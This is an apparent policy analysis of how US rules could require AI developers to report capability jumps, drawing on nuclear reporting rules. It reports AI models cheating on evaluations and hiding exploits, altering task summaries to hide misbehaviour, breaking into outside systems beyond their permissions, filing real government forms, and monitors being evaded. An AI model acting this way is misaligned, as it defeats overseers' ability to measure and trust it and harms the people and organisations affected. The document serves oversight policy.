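A bill in Congress, H.R. 9477, would require AI developers to report some capabilities before they cause harm. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June 2026 (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). Reportable matters include capabilities that could materially help cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and evidence that a model "when unprompted" can speed up or automate AI research (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). Developers would have seven days from discovery to send a first report and could add to it later, according to the sponsor's announcement (Gladewater Mirror, *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*).

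The bill leaves the hardest part, setting the reporting thresholds, to the Commerce Department. A workable threshold lets an employee tell on a particular day that a report is due. It also has to cover only the gains that change the risk, because nearly every training run makes a model better at something.

### A score on a benchmark

The simplest trigger is a score above a set number on a named test. It resembles a limit in a reactor's technical specifications, such as the limit on boron concentration in a tank of emergency cooling water. Staff only have to compare a result with the limit, but somebody has to choose the test and decide how to score it.

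In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to estimate the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended on how it treated the model's cheating. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid exploits in its early submissions to learn about the tests it would face.

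| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | Over 270 | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

If a rule required a report for any estimate above 24 hours, OpenAI would have to report under two of METR's three methods but not under the standard one. Even the standard result is uncertain, since its interval runs from well below 24 hours to well above it. METR didn't consider any of the figures robust. It concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the 11.3-hour estimate roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos.

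A developer that wanted to avoid a report could therefore pick the lowest figure without saying anything false. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the scoring method in advance. The obvious method, counting cheating as failure, could hide something the regulator wants to know about, because a model that breaks into the grading system to get the answers has shown some skill at breaking into systems.

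*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes other weaknesses of benchmarks. Results depend on the tools testers give the model, test questions leak into training data, and a test stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached that point on all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations. A developer could also keep a score down by using weak tools, or put off a report by testing late. An AI rule could deal with late testing as the NRC does, by counting the reporting deadline from the day the test was due.

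### A rise within a set period

A trigger based on the size of a capability gain would be closer to the NRC's treatment of fuel cladding, where companies must report failures that exceed what they expected. An AI developer could write down a forecast before training a model and report any result above the forecast range.

Evaluators already make this kind of comparison. METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, "on-trend" improvement and estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is nearly five times the bottom, so if a rule required a report whenever the time horizon doubled, measurement error could trigger one. Running the old and new models on the same tasks reduces this problem somewhat, because some of the errors will then affect both results.

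The developer would have to choose a baseline, and could choose one that makes reports less likely. It might forecast more progress than it expects, or split a large gain into several small internal updates that each look normal. A model could also pass a dangerous level through steady improvement, without any single jump.

People who measure the trend also disagree about it. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that Anthropic's benchmarking suggests its Mythos models started a new, higher trend line. As of August, independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up. Whether a jump is reportable could therefore depend on which index the rule uses.

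### A threshold in the developer's own framework

Large developers publish safety frameworks with capability thresholds, so a rule could require a report when a model crosses one. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the emergency declaration, where the company also judges for itself whether it has reached a threshold. But the NRC approves a plant's emergency plan, whereas AI developers write their own frameworks and can change them.

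Applying a threshold takes a lot of judgement. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical cyber level. The model can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them without human help. Or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. Engineers who agree on every test result could still disagree about whether five systems count as "many".

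Outside experts may also reject the developer's conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about AI that does AI research and found its conclusion inadequately supported. The problems included the size and wording of a staff survey. METR also thought the argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

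A reporting duty would give companies a reason to write high or vague thresholds. A regulator could set a few thresholds itself, or at least require a report whenever a company raises one.

### The share of AI research done by AI

A developer whose models do much of its research may improve the next model faster, and its staff may understand less of how the improvement was made. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. On Anthropic's six-level scale of automation, the fourth level, "leads", means that a person gives the AI a broad instruction and supervises while it does most of the job. At the third level, "collaborates", the AI does large chunks of work under close direction. More than 90 per cent of the work was at "collaborates" or above, and none was fully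 autonomous.

The closest nuclear criterion covers a major loss of emergency capability, and the NRC declined to define that loss by a single percentage of lost sirens. A single percentage of work led by AI would also be a poor threshold, because an AI that leads a quarter of a company's bug fixes may matter less than one that leads a tenth of its decisions about what to train.

The percentage also depends on whether it is measured in tasks or hours. If a company has 80 one-hour tasks and 20 tasks of 20 hours each, and AI leads 26 of the short ones, its share is 26 per cent by number of tasks but about 5 per cent by hours. A company could also move work from "leads" to "collaborates" by having staff supervise more closely on paper. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built its index from internal work records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic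 says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk. A common list of research tasks, which Epoch AI has proposed as a shared vocabulary for company reports, would make such figures easier to compare.

The House bill might not cover this rise, because Claude works from a prompt at the "leads" level. If the Commerce Department read "unprompted" strictly, a company could reach 26 per cent, or 80, without having to report on that ground.

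With figures for only February and August, nobody outside Anthropic can tell when the share passed 10 per cent. It's also hard to see what a regulator would do within a day of learning that it had, so a share of this kind suits a regular report better than an urgent call.

### A safeguard that fails or falls behind

Safeguards include the isolated environments in which models run code and the monitors that check what the models do. A failed safeguard resembles a safety function that could have failed. A model becoming too capable for a safeguard is closer to an unanalyzed condition, because the safeguard works as designed but the analysis behind it assumed a weaker model.

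Deciding which failures to report takes judgement. In August, Anthropic's main monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by its AI agents, or at least 21,000. Reporting each one would be pointless because the monitor had worked. A rule could instead cover harmful actions that the monitor missed and a later check caught, with an exception for cases where another, redundant barrier held. Like the NRC's, that exception would have to exclude flaws shared between barriers. If a company used copies of one model both as agents and as monitors, a single weakness might defeat both.

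A developer can test its safeguards before they fail. Chan and colleagues suggest instructing a model to sabotage research in a controlled setting and recording how often the company's oversight catches it. This resembles a nuclear plant's regular tests of its standby pumps. If the detection rate fell from 95 to 70 per cent after a model upgrade, the company would know that its monitoring had not kept up with the model. But such tests take considerable effort, they can't fully reproduce real work, and a company could pass them by choosing forms of sabotage that are easy to detect.

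A low number of incidents isn't fully reassuring. METR warned that if future models misbehave much less often, they may have learned to evade detection.

This trigger covers events that don't involve a new capability and wouldn't show up in benchmark scores. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and in May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic itself reported this to the government and disclosed it in October.

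### A finding that nobody can rule the threshold out

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company told Axios first (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). A rule could require developers to report such doubt. The NRC's guidance on broken equipment also treats significant doubt as enough reason to act.

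Developers would need guidance on how much doubt requires a report, because they can strictly rule out very little. A company could also avoid the trigger by never asking its engineers or never recording their answer. One remedy is to make the company's own precautions a second trigger. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, and a pause is as easy to date as the start of a required reactor shutdown. But people may hesitate to take a precaution if it obliges them to call the regulator, a concern that commenters raised in 1983 about reporting evacuations.

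The date of discovery is uncertain even in this well-documented case. In its post of 7 August, OpenAI wrote that evaluations "over the past few days" had led it to the conclusion "last night", which was 6 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives the date as 7 August. A one-day difference hardly matters in a 60-day reporting period, but it could use up all of a 24-hour one.

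OpenAI then took until 1 September to confirm the finding. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that contamination had affected the result, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did well and also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

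If Part 21's deadlines had applied, and OpenAI had used all the time they allow, the dates would have been as follows.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Discovery: first document identifying a possible hazard | 6 August |
| Evaluation or interim report due | 5 October |
| Evaluation ends and confirms the Critical level | 1 September |
| OpenAI releases Astra | 3 September |
| Officer must know by | 9 September |
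| First notice to the government due | 11 September |
| Written report due | 9 October |

OpenAI would not have owed an interim report, because it finished the evaluation within 60 days. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives the release date as 3 September, and the first formal notice to the government could have come eight days later. In practice the company's officers must have known the result by 1 September, when the company published it, so the notice would have been due on 3 September. OpenAI's voluntary announcement came 27 days before the release.

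Under Part 21, the NRC lets suppliers evaluate a deviation before reporting it, because most deviations in relays and valves turn out to be harmless. A "cannot rule out" finding about an AI model already comes from an evaluation, so an AI rule that borrowed the interim report would do better to require it as soon as the company has that doubt, before the full evaluation.

### Proposals for disclosure, and their authors' reasons

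In October 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argued in Time that a company should inform the public when it first observes a major new capability, as measured by its own safety plan. They proposed this framework trigger because outsiders had little way of knowing what companies had already built.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* in 2025. The report argued that companies could use their best systems to speed up their own research before releasing them, while outsiders saw only weaker products. A company could then lose control of those systems, or gain a great deal of power without anyone noticing. The report recommended that companies share specific information about internal use with selected outsiders, including governments.

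Work from 2026 has concentrated on automated research. Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures because benchmarks, the main existing evidence, may not show how much research AI does or whether oversight is keeping up. They advised governments to set up confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals, since some of the figures are commercially sensitive. Among the items they suggested reporting to governments are the use of AI in high-stakes decisions and attempts by AI systems to subvert research. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic similarly argued that public benchmarks can't show how far AI is speeding up AI development, and that this takes direct evidence from inside companies.

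Fist and colleagues want more disclosure because automated research could produce rapid gains "with limited warning". They would like companies to publish, among other figures, the performance gap between internal and public models, which is close to a direct measure of a capability jump. But they oppose a legal mandate for such figures and would limit mandatory public disclosure to risk management. They support incident reporting laws, including the AI Incident Reporting Act.

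The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours and periodic confidential summaries of the risks of internal use. Its definition of an incident begins with unauthorised access to a model (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill therefore looks closer to the state laws than to a capability trigger, and one of its sponsors says it would make those state laws federal (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In mid-September its main sponsor was hoping for a committee hearing in November.

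The federal government has tried regular reports before. In January 2024 it used the Defense Production Act to collect information privately from developers, and that September it proposed a rule to make the reports permanent but never finalized it.

None of these proposals appears to draw on the NRC's event or defect rules. The AI Incident Reporting Act is the most similar in form, with its quick first report and later supplements, but the sponsor's announcement doesn't mention reactors.

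### When the model, the test or the computers come from another company

An AI developer buys in some of what its safety depends on, so a version of Part 21 would need to identify its suppliers.

| What the developer buys | Supplier | Possible defect | Who can judge the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of another company's model | The company that trained it | An update makes the model better at breaking into computers | The buyer, who knows what the model can reach, with the supplier's help |
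| A freely downloadable model | Often nobody under contract | Hidden behaviour or an unmeasured ability | The developer that chose to rely on it |
| An outside evaluation | The evaluator | A faulty test makes a dangerous model look weak | The evaluator for the test, the developer for the consequences |
| Cloud computing | The cloud company | A flaw lets a model out of its isolated environment | The developer, who knows what the model can do |

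Part 21 would fit the cloud company best. A flaw in its isolation software is a departure from what the customer bought, and the same flaw may affect several developers, just as a defective relay may be installed at a dozen plants. The cloud company probably couldn't tell how dangerous the flaw was, because it wouldn't know which customer was testing a model that could exploit it. Under Part 21, it would then have five working days to tell its customers so they could evaluate the flaw themselves. Five days seems too long when the model being tested can find such flaws itself.

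A model bought from a supplier is harder to cover. Part 21 uses the contract as the standard for a part, and in practice a deviation usually means that the part does less than it should. A capability jump means that a model does more, and few buyers would think to set a maximum in the contract. Either the buyer would have to specify what the model must not be able to do, or the rule would have to use a different standard. Part 21 also limits the main type of defect to components that the supplier has delivered, which would exclude any model that has not left the company that trained it.

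The NRC's idea of dedication is useful for freely downloadable models. A developer that uses such a model for safety, for example as a monitor, would test the characteristics that matter and take on the duty to report defects. The developer might never hear about a problem that the original maker discovers later, which is also a weakness of the nuclear version.

Evaluators may know the most about a model's capabilities but be the least free to disclose them. METR tested Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve what METR published. METR thinks such confidentiality is reasonable. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions. But METR noted that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information, and it told readers not to treat the evaluation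 as robust formal oversight.

Part 21 covers firms that provide testing and consulting services for reactors, and it gives their officers a personal duty to notify the NRC. A similar duty for AI evaluators would have to override non-disclosure agreements, at least for confidential reports to the government. The evaluator often could not judge the whole hazard, because it sees the model but not the company's internal safeguards. It could still report that a result had passed a threshold and leave the developer to explain why the risk was acceptable.

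### An illustrative ladder of triggers and deadlines

The table below is only an illustration of how these triggers could fit together. Nobody has proposed it, and the numbers are assumptions.

| Trigger | Report due | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system gets past a safeguard and may still be able to act outside its limits | 1 hour | First detection by any employee or monitor |
| The company can't rule out that a model has reached a danger threshold on the regulator's list, or restricts work on the model for that reason | 24 hours | The finding or the restriction, whichever comes first |
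| A scheduled test shows that a safeguard has fallen below its required detection rate, or that a model exceeds the range forecast before training | 7 days | The result, or the day the test was due if it was late |
| The evaluation of an earlier report ends | 2 days | The conclusion |
| The evaluation is still unfinished | Interim report every 30 days | The first report |
| Full written account | 60 days | The start of the original deadline |
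| Share of research led by AI; new permissions for AI agents; changes to the company's thresholds | Every 3 months | Calendar |

One hour to report an active breach is demanding, but OpenAI's internal procedure is about as fast. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system picks up concerning activity. When the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff who can't conclusively dismiss the alarm within 30 minutes are expected to pause the activity. The seven-day limit comes from the House bill. The interim reports are more frequent than Part 21's because Fist and colleagues consider a scenario in which large capability jumps arrive every week or even every day, so a 60-day evaluation could end after several newer models had been built.

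OpenAI could easily have met these reporting deadlines for Astra. Its first report would have been due on the night of 7 August, and it published its finding earlier that day. The confirmed result would have been due by 3 September and a full account by 5 October.

Sol would have been a harder case, because the ladder would need a rule for disputed scores. A cautious rule would require a report if any reasonable scoring method put the model above its forecast. OpenAI would then probably have reported Sol, since few forecasts would have allowed for 270 hours, even though METR didn't consider it unusually capable. The report could include all three estimates and METR's doubts about them, and OpenAI could retract it later.

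Quarterly reporting of Anthropic's research index would have added a figure for May, between those for February and August. If the share rose steadily, it would have been about 13 per cent in May, and officials could have asked about it while it was still rising.

Whoever receives these reports has to understand them well enough to ask such questions. Fist and colleagues would concentrate the government's expertise in the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, give it at least $84 million a year, and let it place staff inside the companies. Those staff could also help with the ladder's weakest step, the 24-hour report, which a company could delay by not putting its doubts in writing.

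## Whether the nuclear record supports timed reports of capability jumps

The argument for borrowing the NRC's deadlines rests on four claims about AI developers and whoever would receive their reports:

1. People inside the company can tell that something reportable has happened at about the time it happens.
2. The company will report it even when the report could damage the company.
3. The number of reports stays low enough for the recipient to read them properly.
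4. The recipient can do something useful within the deadline.

The deadline never starts if staff don't recognise the event. If nobody can act on a report within hours, a quarterly report would be just as useful and take less work.

### Recognising a jump when it happens

A reactor trip sets off alarms, and plants can identify many other reportable events by checking written limits, though a broken standby pump can go unnoticed for weeks. AI developers took much longer than that to notice several serious events in 2026.

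| Incident | When it happened | When the company recognised it | When it told those affected | When the public learned of the model's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| An OpenAI agent gets into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
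| Anthropic models break into three organisations during tests | From April | 23 to 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |

The dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's technical report on the intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from emails and text messages tabled in parliament, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is the company's own account of its tests. By 27 July Anthropic had reached only two of the three organisations.

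A 72-hour deadline, counted from discovery, would have made little difference to most of these delays. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic sent its notices three days after identifying the breaches. Only the Medicare notice was clearly slow. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, so a 72-hour rule would have required notice by 15 August at the latest, 26 days earlier than the company gave it. That would still have been 57 days after the breach.

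The case for a deadline looks stronger if discovery means the first sighting, as it usually does for an LER. Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to one of the company's cyber evaluations, and the people on call advised that it could continue. On 5 July another alert led to the discovery that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, made some fixes and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

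Under the illustrative ladder, OpenAI's first report would have been due around 26 May, more than six weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The leaders responsible for incidents didn't understand the significance of what the agents were doing. Counting the deadline from the first sighting should prevent this kind of delay, but only if the people who see the first signs know they have to pass them on.

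These were all breaches, though, and a jump in capability may produce no visible event. Engineers set a reactor's limits by deciding in advance what the plant must be able to do, but a developer learns what a model can do by testing it, and the test may be late or badly designed. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to know whether results hold outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations are getting less accurate as systems become more complex.

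Unlike a broken pump, the model can also interfere with the evidence. On 9 July OpenAI discovered that versions of GPT-5.6 Sol had altered their own task summaries during training to hide mistakes or misbehaviour from users, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, after spending three weeks trying to defeat it.

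Anthropic's experience suggests that developers recognize incidents late partly because they haven't looked for them. The company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, although the records had been there since April. Six of the runs, or about one in 23,500, were involved in the breaches. The NRC requires scheduled tests to find hidden pump failures, and an AI rule could likewise require scheduled capability tests and reviews of agents' activity. Without required tests, developers could reduce what they had to report by looking less.

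An incident can reveal a capability. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's models took hours to carry out an attack that would typically take a talented human hacker a couple of weeks, according to people familiar with the incident cited in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. A developer should have to treat such a result like a score from a planned test.

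### Reporting against the company's interest

Nuclear licensees had resident inspectors on site, yet many adopted the reading of Part 21 that required fewer reports, and employees at Davis-Besse made false statements to the NRC. AI companies also have strong reasons not to report capability jumps, and fewer outsiders can check on them.

Commercial secrecy matters more in AI than at a power plant, since a reactor's owner gives little away by admitting that a valve leaks. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR worked partly from internal data, and Anthropic's redactions kept it from giving more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions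 in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would give others a roadmap for going faster.

That second reason is a safety argument and may well be right, but it applies much less to a confidential report than to publication. A government office could learn that a model had crossed a threshold without learning how the company trained it.

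A report can also become evidence. After the Hugging Face intrusion, 15 states demanded that evidence be preserved, and California's attorney general was reportedly investigating, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's November report appeared, so bad news could have cost the company money.

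Often, nobody else is likely to reveal the problem. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed the break-in. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect OpenAI's agent (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). Fines don't add much pressure either. Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it.

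Outside researchers did discover one case, and on 4 September they published a report on about 17,000 posts that AI agents had left on a dormant German wiki for software developers. A day later OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web noted that the posts did not fit cleanly into any category in the EU's Code of Practice, so even a company more willing to disclose them might have had no clear duty to do so.

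OpenAI then set its own reporting rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September with six reports of models behaving in ways the company hadn't intended. OpenAI had discovered at least two of these cases on 25 May, 114 days earlier. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's admission that its disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often waited until it could group several together.

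Under its framework, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, including those where OpenAI may have to notify someone outside the company. Part 21 has a similar gap, but a supplier must send an interim report by day 60.

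Companies sometimes disclose things that hurt them. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra before it had confirmed them, and Anthropic published its breaches even though the victims it reached hadn't noticed anything. These disclosures show that some companies would report willingly under a reporting rule. They can't show how much the same companies left out, and a company under more financial pressure might behave differently.

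### Embedded evaluators in place of resident inspectors

AI's closest equivalent to a resident inspector is the embedded evaluator, an outside researcher who works inside a company with access to its staff and records. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators on 12 September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment. By early December both companies had signed up evaluators.

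| Evaluator | Company | What it will do | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Anthropic | Observe training, speak to staff, examine how the company builds and uses models | Anthropic pays it, and the two firms run a joint business group |
| METR | Anthropic | Research with employee-level access | Six people |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Assess whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether safeguards would catch it | Six people for four months; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material |
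| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Check the quality of tests for unwanted behaviour | Six weeks; it can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Study the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the Accenture arrangement and an open letter in which a group of evaluators argues that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses. Nuclear safety has an older version of this problem, and one answer is that the NRC, not the plant, employs the resident inspectors.

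METR's six researchers at Anthropic have no such conflict, but they are a small team. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs pointed out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and processes established over decades. A six-person team would spend most of its time keeping up with the company's internal documents.

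OpenAI signed its four agreements on 16 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that the agreements fell well short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they may talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is the task closest to a resident inspector's job and the one that would matter most for finding missing reports. OpenAI describes these assessments as a first phase, so the access may improve.

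In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whatever the reason, the remaining staff may be more careful about what they tell evaluators, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

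Embedded evaluators could still make a reporting rule work better if the law required them to notify the government themselves. Their contracts are currently with the companies, and the published terms don't require them to tell an official if they see that a model has crossed a threshold. If a company knew that an evaluator would report the finding anyway, it would have little reason to delay.

### How many reports there would be

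At the long-run average of 3.6 calls per reactor per year, a fleet of 100 reactors makes about 360 calls to the NRC annually. A rule that required a report whenever a model set a new overall record would produce about seven a year, judging by Epoch AI's count of 17 changes in the lead among frontier models between February 2024 and June 2026. Other triggers would give very different totals.

| Trigger | Reports |
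|---|---|
| NRC calls, 100 reactors | About 360 a year |
| A new model takes the overall lead | About 7 a year |
| Any of five developers beats its own internal record, once a month each | 60 a year |
| The same, once a week each | 260 a year |
| Every action that Anthropic's main monitor blocked | At least 21,000 in August alone |

The third and fourth rows are assumptions, because outsiders don't know how often internal models set records. Even the weekly rate is below the number of calls the NRC already handles. Volume is therefore a problem only for triggers that count routine safeguard activity.

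But a small number of reports is useful only if they cover the right events. Most new records are ordinary progress, and a government office would learn little from seven letters a year reporting that the best model had improved somewhat. Meanwhile, a model that ranked second overall could become much better at breaking into computers without triggering a report. Records also usually become public when the company releases the model, but the rule is meant to reveal internal models earlier.

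Each report would also take more work to read than a call about a reactor trip. METR's researchers drew on about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data for their November report. A government team that spent that long on each of seven reports a year, one after another, would need about 77 weeks. The NRC can screen LERs with its computer models of plants, and nothing comparable exists for AI models.

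A better trigger would require a developer to report only when a gain in one of a few dangerous skills exceeded its forecast. That would probably produce more than seven reports a year but fewer than the NRC receives, and each would describe something that surprised the company. The wording would need testing in practice. Vague wording once brought the NRC a flood of calls about lost emergency equipment, and the phrase "control near-miss" in the federal AI guidance could easily bring in too many reports as well.

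### Who could act within hours

The NRC has an officer on duty at all times, inspectors at every site, and the power to order a reactor to shut down. The Medicare case shows what can happen to an urgent message without that kind of organisation to handle it.

At 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the email in a routine check at 2.12 pm on Friday, nearly 36 hours later. They began validating the problem on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Albanese criticised OpenAI for waiting almost a month to send the email, but a one-hour reporting deadline wouldn't have sped up the response once it arrived.

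In the United States it isn't clear whom a developer should call. In September OpenAI was still working on a proposed way to report incidents to the government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Several bodies could do part of the job:

- CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, can warn companies and order civilian federal agencies to secure their own systems. It has no general power to make an AI developer stop using a model.
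- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models and would understand a technical report best, but it can't enforce anything.
- The White House's Super Intelligence Force has demanded immediate disclosure without a law behind it.
- California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports under SB 53 and coordinates the response to disasters, which is useful once people are in danger.

The European Commission has stronger formal powers, since the AI Act lets it require a developer to reduce a model's risks or take the model off the market. But those powers were written for models already available in the EU, and they would be slow and awkward to use against a model that has never been released outside the company.

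So no public body appears able to respond to a report by ordering a halt to an internal AI model within hours, as the NRC could with a reactor. A president might try to use emergency powers, but nobody has tested that in court.

The people who can act quickly on a breach usually work outside CISA. Hugging Face ended the July attack itself two days after detecting it, and disclosed the breach before it knew who was responsible, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a public software registry automatically removed a harmful package after about an hour, though 15 systems had already run it. The most useful call after a breach is therefore to the organisation under attack, which can change its passwords and disconnect machines. A call to CISA would also help, because CISA could warn other possible targets.

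It is harder to find an urgent use for a report that a model has simply become more capable. There has been no break-in, and the developer is best placed to restrict the model's access to networks. An official who received the report could telephone to ask whether the developer had done so, which requires no legal power. The NRC uses most of its event notifications in roughly this way, since few of them lead to an inspection. But the question would be nearly as useful the next morning, so a one-day deadline suits this kind of report better than a one-hour deadline.

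Reports can also be useful to other developers. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, and Anthropic says that disclosure prompted the review it began two days later. This is the best evidence from AI for the nuclear approach, because the NRC publishes LERs and passes on suppliers' defect reports in the hope that other companies will respond this way. But OpenAI's report reached Anthropic because it was public. A confidential report to a government office would have had the same effect only if the office had quickly told other companies what to look for.

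*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) puts the policy goal first among seven dimensions of an incident reporting system. The goal of each nuclear rule determines its deadline, and the goals of AI reporting suggest different deadlines for breaches and capability gains.

### Regular reports, with or without urgent ones

Developers could instead report everything on a fixed date, which would avoid arguments about what counts as a jump. Such reports can show changes like the one METR described in November, when it concluded that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. Progress may not have looked unusual on any single day that year, so an event trigger could have missed the change completely.

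A fixed schedule also makes a missing report informative. Under an event rule, a company that sends nothing may have nothing to report or may be hiding something. A quarterly rule could require an officer to sign a statement that no internal model had crossed a listed threshold, and to list the tests the company had run and when. The Davis-Besse case suggests that a false statement of that kind is much easier to prosecute than a failure to call.

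The weakness of regular reports is delay. If a jump is equally likely on any day of a three-month cycle, the government learns of it about 45 days later on average and three months later at worst. Outside review adds further delay. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's February risk report on 8 May, and its reviews of the August report on 20 October and 5 November. A company could use a model to help build its successor and finish the successor before anyone outside had assessed the original.

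On paper, OpenAI already combines scheduled reviews with updates triggered by capability changes. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes the policy, which OpenAI published in May to meet the California and EU rules. The company commits to considering at least every six months whether its EU model reports need updating, and to updating them when it judges that a model's capabilities have changed materially.

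A combined rule would burden developers more than regular reports alone, and it would need two sets of definitions. But the regular reports would make the urgent ones workable. They would contain the forecasts needed to judge whether a result is surprising and the test dates that show whether an evaluation is overdue. They would also give officials some idea of what a normal quarter looks like before an urgent report arrives.

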